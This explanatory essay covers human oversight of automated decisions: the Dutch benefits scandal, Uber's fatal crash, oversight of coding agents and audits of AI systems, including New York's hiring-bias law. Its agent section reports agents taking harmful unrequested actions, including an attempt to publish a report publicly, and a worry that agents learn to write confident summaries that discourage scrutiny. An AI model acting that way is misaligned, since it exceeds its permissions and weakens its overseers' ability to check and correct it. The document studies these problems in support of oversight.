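In the Netherlands, officials did examine individual cases, but they knew too little about why they had received them. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check. The official was not told what had made the score high.

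Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised an application's risk score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer who knows that an application was flagged partly because the parent is foreign can ignore that fact, much as an Allegheny call worker ignored a ten-year-old prison term, but a reviewer who knows only that it was flagged as risky has a reason to keep looking until they find something.

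Officials could ask parents for documents, stop payments during an investigation and decide whether a claim met the rules. They had much less control over the penalty, because the office took an all-or-nothing approach. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share of the costs, the office could demand the whole €10,000 back. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and by 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000 as victims.

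In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the law allowed officials to ask for a proportionate amount. Before that ruling, a lenient official would have gone against the courts as well as the office.

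Telling officials why the model had selected a case would therefore have protected some parents from unfair suspicion, but not from a demand for full repayment if a check found a small mistake. The model was also only one of the ways an investigation could start. Many of the families who suffered most came under suspicion because the office was investigating their childminding agency and treated the agency's clients as a group. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly towards one such group and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. As in Australia, someone who examined the policy itself found the fault but had no power to correct it.

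### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares a person who is blamed for a system's failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what the system did. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

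The death of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car in 2018, is a partial example of human oversight becoming a formality. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

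The investigators concluded that the driver would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road, so some of the blame is fair. But she did not choose to switch off the braking or to work alone, and those decisions left her attention as the only protection in a task that people do badly.

It is arguably worth naming a responsible person even if that person catches few errors, because somebody has to hear the complaint, explain the decision and put it right. Robodebt's recipients had no phone number for the compliance division, and their notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so even those who could prove their income struggled to find someone to show their evidence to. A named person may also take more care because their reputation is at stake. One experienced programmer, whose account appears below, reads every line of code that an AI system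 writes because colleagues will expect them to explain it in meetings.

This argument supports making people responsible for what they can control. A caseworker can answer for whether they read a file and listened to the recipient. Whoever sets the caseload should answer for the 90 seconds, and whoever approved an unlawful rule should answer for the rule. If an organisation puts only the caseworker's name on the decision, the people affected are left to blame someone who can't fix the problem.

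### Overseeing an AI agent

An AI agent worsens the shortage of time because it carries out a task through many actions, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Often the person who gives the agent the task is also the only person overseeing it.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee AI agents. All but one used agents several times a week. The developers limited what the agent could do, for instance by listing things it must never delete, and agreed a plan with it before it started. They then reviewed the result. Very few watched the agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. Some had found that correcting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track, so they stopped it and started again.

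Reviewing the result was difficult too. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and they had to recheck everything after each correction they requested in case the agent had changed something else. Many relied on shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed the tests, and that a quick look would reveal any serious problem. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew least. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

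Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. Some are sensible, since a good test can find errors that a tired reader would miss. But the agent may also have written the tests, in which case the code and the tests can reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. The study is small, and the researchers and 12 of the participants worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants gave agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why so few felt the need to watch. Agents now work for hours at a time, so watching them is more useful but much less practical.

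Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Many had also found ways to see fewer requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

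Most commands are harmless, so the 97% does not by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, which now makes these checks in Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers added little even as a backup. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers caught six of them, so requiring both to approve would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

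Anthropic, which reported these results, was about to make auto mode the default and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people probably take more care with files they could lose. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so the classifier may have done better partly because it blocked more commands of every kind. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is so low that routine approval is probably a weak safeguard even after allowing for these objections.

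Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The AI took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their mode and may have chosen differently for risky work, and because an AI model graded the harm. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. This change moves most users from being in the loop to being on the loop, although the system returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

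Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that user fatigue is only part of the problem. Overseeing an agent requires concentration, scepticism and knowledge of the task, and they believe that prolonged use of agents weakens all three, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent can learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The next version would then be even harder to oversee.

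Anthropic's experiment supports the short-term part of this argument, since testers did worse after many requests. The claim about lasting damage to skills is less certain. It relies largely on research into other kinds of AI use and older automation, and the colonoscopy studies described earlier had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

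Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, including regular breaks, practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They would also separate the person who approves an agent's work from the person who benefits from it. This would remove an obvious reason to approve, but it requires paying a second person, and a developer working alone cannot do it. Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, but this did not protect people from bad advice in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether their remedies work together. They also acknowledge that monitoring how quickly reviewers approve things is a form of workplace surveillance.

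### Approving only what matters

Their most promising proposal is to ask for approval only before consequential actions, such as deleting a database, making a payment or publishing a file. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, and its user has two hours for review. If the user checks everything, each action gets about seven seconds. If the system instead refers 40 actions to the user, including four of the dangerous ones, each gets three minutes. A user who would have caught 15% of the five dangerous actions when checking everything needs to catch only 19% of the four to do as well, and should do much better with 25 times as long to look at each. Dangerous actions would also be less rare among those the user sees, which should make them easier to notice.

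The higher rejection rate for plans gives this approach some support, because it suggests that people engage when a request is infrequent and the decision is meaningful. But a user may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a danger. Asking less often is also not enough by itself. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many requests. The request has to explain what the command would do, to which files, and whether the user could undo it, since many people cannot tell this from a line of code.

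Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and this is hard. In one incident that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Uploading a file is usually harmless, so a fixed list of risky commands could easily miss an upload that is dangerous only because of its destination. The classifier stopped this one, but users can't refuse an action that the classifier doesn't show them. In the example above, the fifth dangerous action goes ahead without anyone looking at it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

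Selective approval suits programming because most of what a coding agent does is trivial or easy to reverse. It helps an employer or a benefits office much less, because almost every decision they make matters to the person it concerns. If the employer in the hiring example seeks approval only for rejections, its reviewers still have 832 to read. The employer can pay for the review time or use the tool for fewer decisions.

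## How an ethics-based audit is carried out

In Australia and the Netherlands, lawyers who examined a policy as a whole found faults that officials handling single cases could not correct. An ethics-based audit assigns someone to carry out this kind of examination, using ethical principles as the baseline.

### What an auditor looks at

Mökander and colleagues distinguish an ethics-based audit from a legal compliance check, a code of conduct and a certificate. A compliance check establishes whether an organisation has obeyed the law, whereas an ethics-based audit covers what it ought to do beyond that. For example, the hiring tool might mark down applicants who have been out of work for a year. This may well be legal, but an employer that has promised to judge people only on their ability to do the job would break that promise.

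A code of conduct contains promises, and an audit provides evidence of whether the organisation keeps them. That evidence can support a certificate, in which a third party confirms that an organisation or product has reached a certain standard. An organisation can also commission an audit purely to find out what is wrong. The auditor may be one of the organisation's own departments, as long as it works independently of the managers whose systems it examines.

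Auditors can look for faults in the system's purpose, its code or its effects. In a functionality audit, they examine the reasoning behind the system's decisions. If the hiring tool favours people who resemble current staff, auditors can question that reasoning before seeing any results. In a code audit, they read the source code and might discover that the tool counts a job with no end date as zero years of experience. In an impact audit, they measure how the outputs affect people, including how serious and common the effects are. For example, they might compare the tool's recommendations for men and women.

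Mökander and colleagues recommend combining all these approaches, partly because most serious failures of automated systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Robodebt's unlawful averaging rule was one such requirement.

### The hiring tool in eight steps

Existing frameworks for such audits broadly follow the same procedure, which the Information Accountability Foundation summarised in eight steps in 2019. Applied to the hiring tool, with invented details, the steps might look like this:

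| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the purpose | The contract with the provider and interviews with managers | A statement of which jobs the tool covers and what it should achieve |
| 2. Define the criteria | The employer's principles | Tests, each with a measure and a pass mark |
| 3. Disclose the process | Data sources, training records and a list of everyone who handles the output | A map from the CV to the rejection letter, with a responsible person at each point |
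| 4. Assess the impact | The 1,000 recommendations, applicants' sex and age, and complaints | An estimate of whom the tool harms, how badly and how often |
| 5. Weigh benefits against risks | The hours saved, the harms found in step 4 and the possible remedies | A written reason for keeping, changing or dropping the tool |
| 6. Check reliability, safety and transparency | Test CVs in many layouts and the explanations that applicants receive | Error rates and a list of conditions in which the tool fails |
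| 7. Document the results | The evidence and decisions from the earlier steps | A report that says who must correct what |
| 8. Review periodically | New results and any changes to the tool or the jobs | A fresh comparison with the criteria, and changes to the design |

Step 5 requires a judgement that can't be made by measurement alone. If the tool saves 40 hours of reading but overlooks more suitable women than suitable men, the employer's managers have to decide whether that is acceptable. They can still make a bad choice after a thorough audit.

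The tests in step 6 may also fail to predict how the tool behaves in use. Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests, so the cars looked cleaner than they were. A hiring tool's test results can be misleading even if nobody manipulates them, because real applicants send CVs that no tester thought of. The employer therefore has to repeat the comparison with live results in step 8.

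Mökander and colleagues add seven criteria for the procedure itself. It should be holistic (the auditor treats the tool as part of the organisation that uses it) and traceable (others can see who decided what). It should also be accountable (unethical behaviour leads to proportionate sanctions), strategic (the organisation's incentives support its values), dialectic (auditor and auditee work through problems together), continuous, and able to drive redesign. They concede that hardly any procedure will meet all seven. Some also conflict, since a developer who expects sanctions has a reason to hide the problems that open discussion is meant to uncover.

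### Making "fairness" checkable

Much of the result depends on step 2. Suppose the employer's principle is "we treat applicants fairly". An auditor can't test this until someone says which applicants to compare, what treatment to measure and how large a difference is acceptable.

One possible criterion is that the tool should recommend the same share of suitable men as of suitable women, to within five percentage points. The auditor then needs to determine who is suitable without relying on the tool. Recruiters could read all 1,000 CVs with the names and the tool's recommendations removed, although they may share some of the biases the tool learned from past hiring decisions.

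Suppose the recruiters find a quarter of each group suitable, which is 150 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women. As before, the tool recommended 120 men and 48 women. Of these, 105 men and 42 women were suitable. The same figures pass or fail depending on the criterion:

| Criterion | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommends | 105 of 150 (70%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | Fail |
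| Share of recommended applicants who are suitable | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 42 of 48 (87.5%) | Pass |

Both are reasonable definitions of "fair". The first matters most to a suitable woman whom the tool rejected, and the second to a manager who wants a recommendation to mean the same thing for everyone. An employer that uses only the second can truthfully say that its tool passed a fairness test, even though the tool overlooks 58% of the suitable women and 30% of the suitable men.

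A usable pass mark also has to specify how much data the auditor needs. Otherwise a good tool may fail by chance, and an employer can dismiss a real gap as bad luck. If a tool has a 60% chance of recommending any suitable applicant, man or woman, luck alone would produce a gap of more than five percentage points between men and women about 40% of the time in a sample of this size. With ten times as many applications, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

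### Who writes what

The eight steps do not specify which documents an organisation must produce or who should write them. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, supplied much of this detail in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They designed a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before a product launches. The auditors assess the product against the company's declared AI principles.

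Their procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors review what the system is for and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. During mapping, they identify everyone involved and interview the developers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. They then collect the product team's records of its data and models, and may require the team to write any that are missing. These records help them decide what to test.

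Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company with two clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The mapping stage reveals that the seemingly harmless booth would work less well for some autistic people and for people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The records also show that nearly 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger. A developer who tested the booth only on similar pictures could easily miss both problems.

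A false alarm from the child abuse tool can separate a family, and a missed case can leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues point out that choosing which error to reduce is a value judgment that measuring accuracy cannot settle. Their auditors would ask the developers to state the values behind the choice. But both clients are invented, so the examples explain the procedure without showing that it works on a real product.

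They describe auditing as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they consider the slowness useful because developers release AI systems so quickly. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, offer something closer to a checklist, with 40 items covering the design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement of a system. Each item specifies the supporting evidence and who must provide it. For the hiring tool, a data scientist would report how the model performs for protected groups, such as women, and the product owner would set up a way for users to complain. When the employer stops using the tool, someone must decide what happens to the applicants' records.

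The completed checklist usually stays confidential. The organisation also produces a short summary for a planned EU database and can publish a scorecard. Floridi and colleagues wrote *capAI* to help providers comply with a draft of the AI Act, so its legal details are out of date, but most of the checklist items would suit any AI system.

The checklist is easy to repeat and makes it hard to forget a topic. But most of its items concern whether the organisation has defined, assessed or documented something. Only three require the model to reach a set level of performance, in training, testing and live use, and the organisation chooses that level itself in an earlier item. The interviews in Raji and colleagues' procedure give auditors a better chance of finding a problem that nobody thought to list, but two auditors may reach different findings.

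### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Researchers rarely get to observe real ethics-based audits. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe one at the drug company AstraZeneca, which had more than 76,000 employees at the time. They observed the preparations and the audit itself over 12 months, and interviewed 18 people.

The baseline for the audit was a set of principles the company had published in November 2020, which said that its use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. An outside professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name, carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021. The firm examined the company's overall rules and structures for AI, then looked in depth at selected projects that developed or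 used AI.

The auditors read documents and questioned managers and developers. They did not run technical tests on individual AI systems or review source code, datasets or outputs in detail. One interviewee complained that the discussion was only about assumptions and the completeness of documents, and said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to confidential material and can improve systems the company has not yet built, but they accept that it cannot verify how an AI system affects people over time. At the employer in the example, auditors using it could confirm that a rule required bias testing and that a manager had signed the form. They would not discover that the tool recommends 70% of suitable men and 42% of suitable women unless someone at the company had already calculated those figures.

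AstraZeneca first struggled to decide what to audit. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical methods. The company's internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add pointless bureaucracy to established work. AstraZeneca settled this with a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

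This was a practical solution, but it did not give the company a complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. This is a serious weakness because an auditee that helps choose the sample can leave out its worst projects, either deliberately or because nobody there thinks of them as AI.

Standards also varied between departments. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients and their data, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same procedure everywhere to check compliance with rules, but adapting the search for risks to each department. This seems sensible, as long as the auditor also looks for risks that the department has not considered. A sales team worried about contracts, for example, might never ask whether its software treats customers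 fairly.

Systems bought from other companies were harder still. AstraZeneca's rules called for robust and inclusive training data, but neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data its suppliers had used. When the auditors asked about one system, an employee said they had tried and failed to get the data. A company that applies strict rules only to the systems it builds also has an incentive to buy the risky ones. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical requirements to purchasing decisions and contracts. The employer in the example, which bought its hiring tool, would need such a contract before it could complete step 3.

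Measuring outcomes was also difficult. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair, because a list of yes-or-no questions can turn into box-ticking. Mökander and Floridi found the resulting discussions the most fruitful part of the audit. They conclude that the main purpose of metrics is to prompt ethical discussion and inform design, rather than to decide whether a system is "ethical". But a company that follows this advice may find it hard to tell whether its systems have improved a year later. The researchers did not try to measure the audit's effect on how AI systems behaved.

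The upcoming audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and departments to set up procedures they could show the auditors. Some interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was distracting from its purpose. Writing the principles had taken more than six months and spreading them through the company another year, but when the auditors arrived, parts of the company still did not know about the document that explained them.

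The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. About four other full-time staff had coordinated the company's work on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. A company with annual revenue of $26 billion can easily afford this, but a small employer might not be able to, and technical tests would have cost extra.

AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford. Mökander and Floridi disclose this and acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report positive results. Their account includes much unflattering detail, which makes it more credible. However, they took notes instead of recording the interviews, and they had signed a confidentiality agreement with the auditor, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation. Both men also helped write *capAI* and the 2021 paper that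 sets out the theory, so much of the case for ethics-based auditing comes from the same small group.

### Choosing one's own test

AstraZeneca wrote the principles that its auditor applied. This allows ethics shopping, and passing an audit means very little when the principles were chosen that way, as when the employer in the example adopts only the fairness criterion that its tool already meets.

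Mökander and colleagues accept that an audit is not good in itself and cannot guarantee good results. They do not expect auditors to settle disagreements about what fairness requires. The auditor's job is to reveal the values that an organisation has built into its system, so that others can question them. They think that whether the employer publicly states and justifies its definition of fairness matters more than which definition it picks.

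An employer that has to write down its criterion before seeing the results can't pick one afterwards that it passes. If it also publishes the criterion, applicants and trade unions can point out that it never checked how many suitable women its hiring tool overlooks.

But the reply depends on publication, since outsiders can't question a choice they can't see. The procedures described here do not ensure publication. AstraZeneca published its principles, but its audit was meant for its own decision-makers. With *capAI*, the detailed protocol is confidential and the public scorecard is optional. In his doctoral thesis, Mökander (2023) warns that people may find it hard to verify a claim that a system has been audited, and that the claim may do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security.

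Publishing a weak test does not make it stronger. The employer could openly admit to using only the second criterion and keep rejecting suitable women unless someone with power over it objected. Mökander and colleagues partly address this by requiring the principles to be "justifiable" and insisting that regulators keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions. For the requirement that principles be justifiable to be meaningful, an auditor would have to be free to report that the baseline itself is too weak.

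Outsiders could also set part of the baseline. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) turns 392 principles from Australian mental health ethics into 1,377 multiple-choice and 2,612 open-ended questions for language models. In tests of 14 models, some that were specialised for mental health did worse than the general models they came from. A developer writing its own test would have little reason to look for this. The developer can't make an outsider's questions easier, although the answers do not show how a model treats a patient.

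### Auditing language models

A test of mental health ethics suits a model that people will use for mental health. But other companies can adapt a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for almost any text task. The model has no single purpose to describe, so its provider can't complete even the first of the eight steps.

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose separate audits of the provider, the model and each product built on it. In a governance audit, the auditor examines how the provider manages risk, whether it has recorded how it built the model, and who is responsible for what. In a model audit, the auditor tests the model after its initial training but before release. In an application audit, the auditor first checks that a product's purpose is legal, ethical and consistent with the model's intended uses, then assesses the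 product's effects on people before launch and during use.

Each audit informs the others. Suppose a company builds the hiring tool on another company's language model, and a model auditor finds that the model misreads Danish CVs more often than English ones. The application auditor can then check whether the toolmaker has dealt with this, perhaps by sending Danish CVs to a reviewer. If the tool still wrongly rejects Danish speakers, the toolmaker reports the cases to the provider, and the governance auditor checks that the provider has a procedure for acting on such reports.

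Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing only the products that affect people is not enough, because some problems are easier to fix at the source. Their argument is convincing for faults in the training data, which hundreds of toolmakers could hardly correct one by one, even if the provider let them see the data.

It is still difficult to test a model without knowing how it will be used. The 2023 paper suggests measuring performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract private information from the training data. For truthfulness, it cites a set of 817 questions from 38 subject areas, but warns that a high score does not show that a model is reliable in a specialised field. Discrimination is harder to assess at this stage because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the local law. A model auditor can find biased training data, but someone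 has to examine a hiring tool built on the model to judge whether it treats applicants unfairly.

Mökander and colleagues based this scheme on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, but did not test it on a model. *BEATS* (2025) develops part of it by scoring language models' answers on measures such as harm prevention and inclusivity. About 26% of the answers received medium to low scores. A toolmaker can use such results to compare models, but not to find out which job applicants would be harmed. The results also depend on how the language models used as graders scored the answers.

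*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that, at companies developing the most capable models, a chief audit executive draw up an audit plan based on the company's main risks and submit it to the board for approval. Auditors would examine the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the company's governance. The surrounding systems need their own review because controls on a model's behaviour don't prevent someone from stealing the model.

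*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) addresses uneven standards by providing definitions, measures and severity grades that auditors can reuse for every system of the same type, with adjustments for some sectors. An auditor who finds that a hiring tool leaks personal data does not have to decide again what counts as a leak or how serious it is. This makes audits easier to compare and gives the auditee less room to negotiate a less demanding test, although someone still has to choose the definitions.

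Language models can produce so many different outputs that auditors need help searching them. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) give some of the work to AI agents in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* One agent suggests prompts that might lead to harmful answers, and another identifies possible failures in the answers. Others draft the auditor's report and combine the findings from many sessions. A human auditor explores the prompts, inspects the answers and reflects on the harm, and the people responsible for the system decide which findings need attention. This could let auditors cover many more cases. But an auditor who relies on the agent's list of possible failures may miss the ones it leaves out, much as a reviewer who starts from a hiring tool's recommendation can miss an error.

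## Measuring bias: New York City's hiring law

An employer that commissions its own ethics-based audit can choose a definition of fairness that its tool already meets. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, takes that choice away from some employers. They must obtain a bias audit, a statistical comparison of how a tool treats different groups of people, and publish the results. City rules prescribe the calculation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial software before.

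### Whom the law covers and what it requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. A tool is covered only if it produces a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and the employer gives that output a lot of weight. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the output alone, weighing it more heavily than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

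The hiring tool in the earlier example falls under the law if recruiters reject everyone it recommends rejecting. If they treat its recommendation as one of several equally important factors, the law doesn't apply to the same software. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters make the decisions. Such statements deserve some scepticism, because participants in the CV experiment described earlier were free to ignore the AI and still reproduced its moderate bias almost exactly.

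An employer covered by the law may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results, the number of applicants in each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also state when it began using the tool. The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

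Local Law 144 does not forbid any audit result. The city's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women are a third as likely to score well as the most successful groups. An employer that published these results would have complied and could keep using the tool under this law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites the public to report a missing audit, summary or notice, but does not mention bad results. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a different city agency enforces the local ones.

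Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that since January 2026, Illinois law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Employers there must tell staff about the AI but do not have to commission a bias audit, so they could break the law without ever having calculated the figures that would reveal it. New York employers must calculate those figures but can leave the tool unchanged.

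### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number who move forward divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The hiring tool in the example recommended 20% of the men and 12% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6.

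US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.6 would be a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove discrimination. Local Law 144 requires calculating the ratio but does not adopt the 0.8 threshold.

Auditors must compare the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. In the "culture fit" example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The law does not cover age, disability or pregnancy, so an audit could still be reassuring even if the tool marked down older women.

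Dividing applicants into smaller groups also makes the ratios less reliable. In another of the city's made-up audits, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's numbers. Omitting these ratios is statistically reasonable, but applicants from the smallest groups may learn very little about how a tool treats people like them.

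### Applicants who do not state their sex

Many applicants leave the questions about sex and race blank, and the required calculations exclude them. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 60 applicants did not state their sex, and ten of them advance. The true ratio depends on who those 60 people are:

| The 60 unknown applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower rate divided by higher |
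|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 |
| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 55 of 160 (34%) | 0.69 |
| All men | 60 of 160 (38%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.83 |
| 30 of each, and five of each advance | 55 of 130 (42%) | 50 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 |
| 30 of each, but only men advance | 60 of 130 (46%) | 45 of 130 (35%) | 0.75 |

In the last row, the ratio still falls below 0.8 even though men and women were equally likely to leave the question blank. The missing answers can therefore hide a problem even in this case.

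People outside the company know even less, because the employer has to publish the number of unknown applicants (60) but not how many of them advanced (ten). If all 60 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 28% (if none of the 60 advanced) to 66% (if all did). Divided by the men's 50%, that gives a ratio between 0.56 and 1.31.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real audits, 83% of which reported that some applicants' sex or race was missing. In several, far more applicants had missing information than complete information. Where an audit gave the number of applicants with missing information, the researchers assumed that they all belonged to one group and calculated the lowest possible ratio for that group. Of the resulting ratios, 70% were below 0.8.

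Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence that a tool passes the four-fifths rule, though they don't measure how many tools were actually biased. The researchers recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for people with unknown characteristics. If all 60 unknown applicants in the example were women, knowing that ten of them advanced would narrow the possible ratio from a range of 0.56 to 1.31 to a single figure, 0.69.

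### Why the median score can hide a gap

Some tools give every applicant a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is enough. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the men's scores are more spread out, with more men at both the top and the bottom:

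| Applicants who advance | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 (above the median) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Top 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The audit would report a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, but an employer that interviewed the top 20 candidates would meet three men for every woman. An audit can also show a gap at the median that disappears at the employer's actual cutoff score.

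The median is useful because an auditor can apply it to a tool whose customers all use different cut-offs. But Gerchick and colleagues call it unrealistic and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. An employer could then look up the ratio at its own cut-off. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to help employers comply with the law, but their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) also lists the law's metrics and impact ratios among the areas that need attention.

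### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even an accurate impact ratio measures only one kind of fairness. The algebra below relates the selection rate to the two criteria in the earlier audit example, written as t and v.

For any group, let p be the share of applicants who are suitable, t the share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommends, v the share of recommended applicants who are suitable, and s the selection rate. The applicants who are both suitable and recommended make up pt of the group, and also sv of it. Therefore

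s = pt/v

If t and v are the same for men and women, the impact ratio depends only on the share of each who are suitable. Suppose 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for a job are suitable, and that t and v are both 80% for each sex. The tool will select 30% of the men and 20% of the women, so its impact ratio is 0.67 even though it meets both of the earlier criteria.

To equalise the selection rates, the provider would have to make t or v differ between the sexes. The tool could find a larger share of the suitable women than of the suitable men, or recommend more unsuitable women. No tool that recommends any suitable applicants can equalise s, t and v when p differs. The difference in p might itself reflect unfairness, such as a job advert that put off qualified women or a biased idea of who is suitable, but an auditor who sees only the ratio can't tell whether it does.

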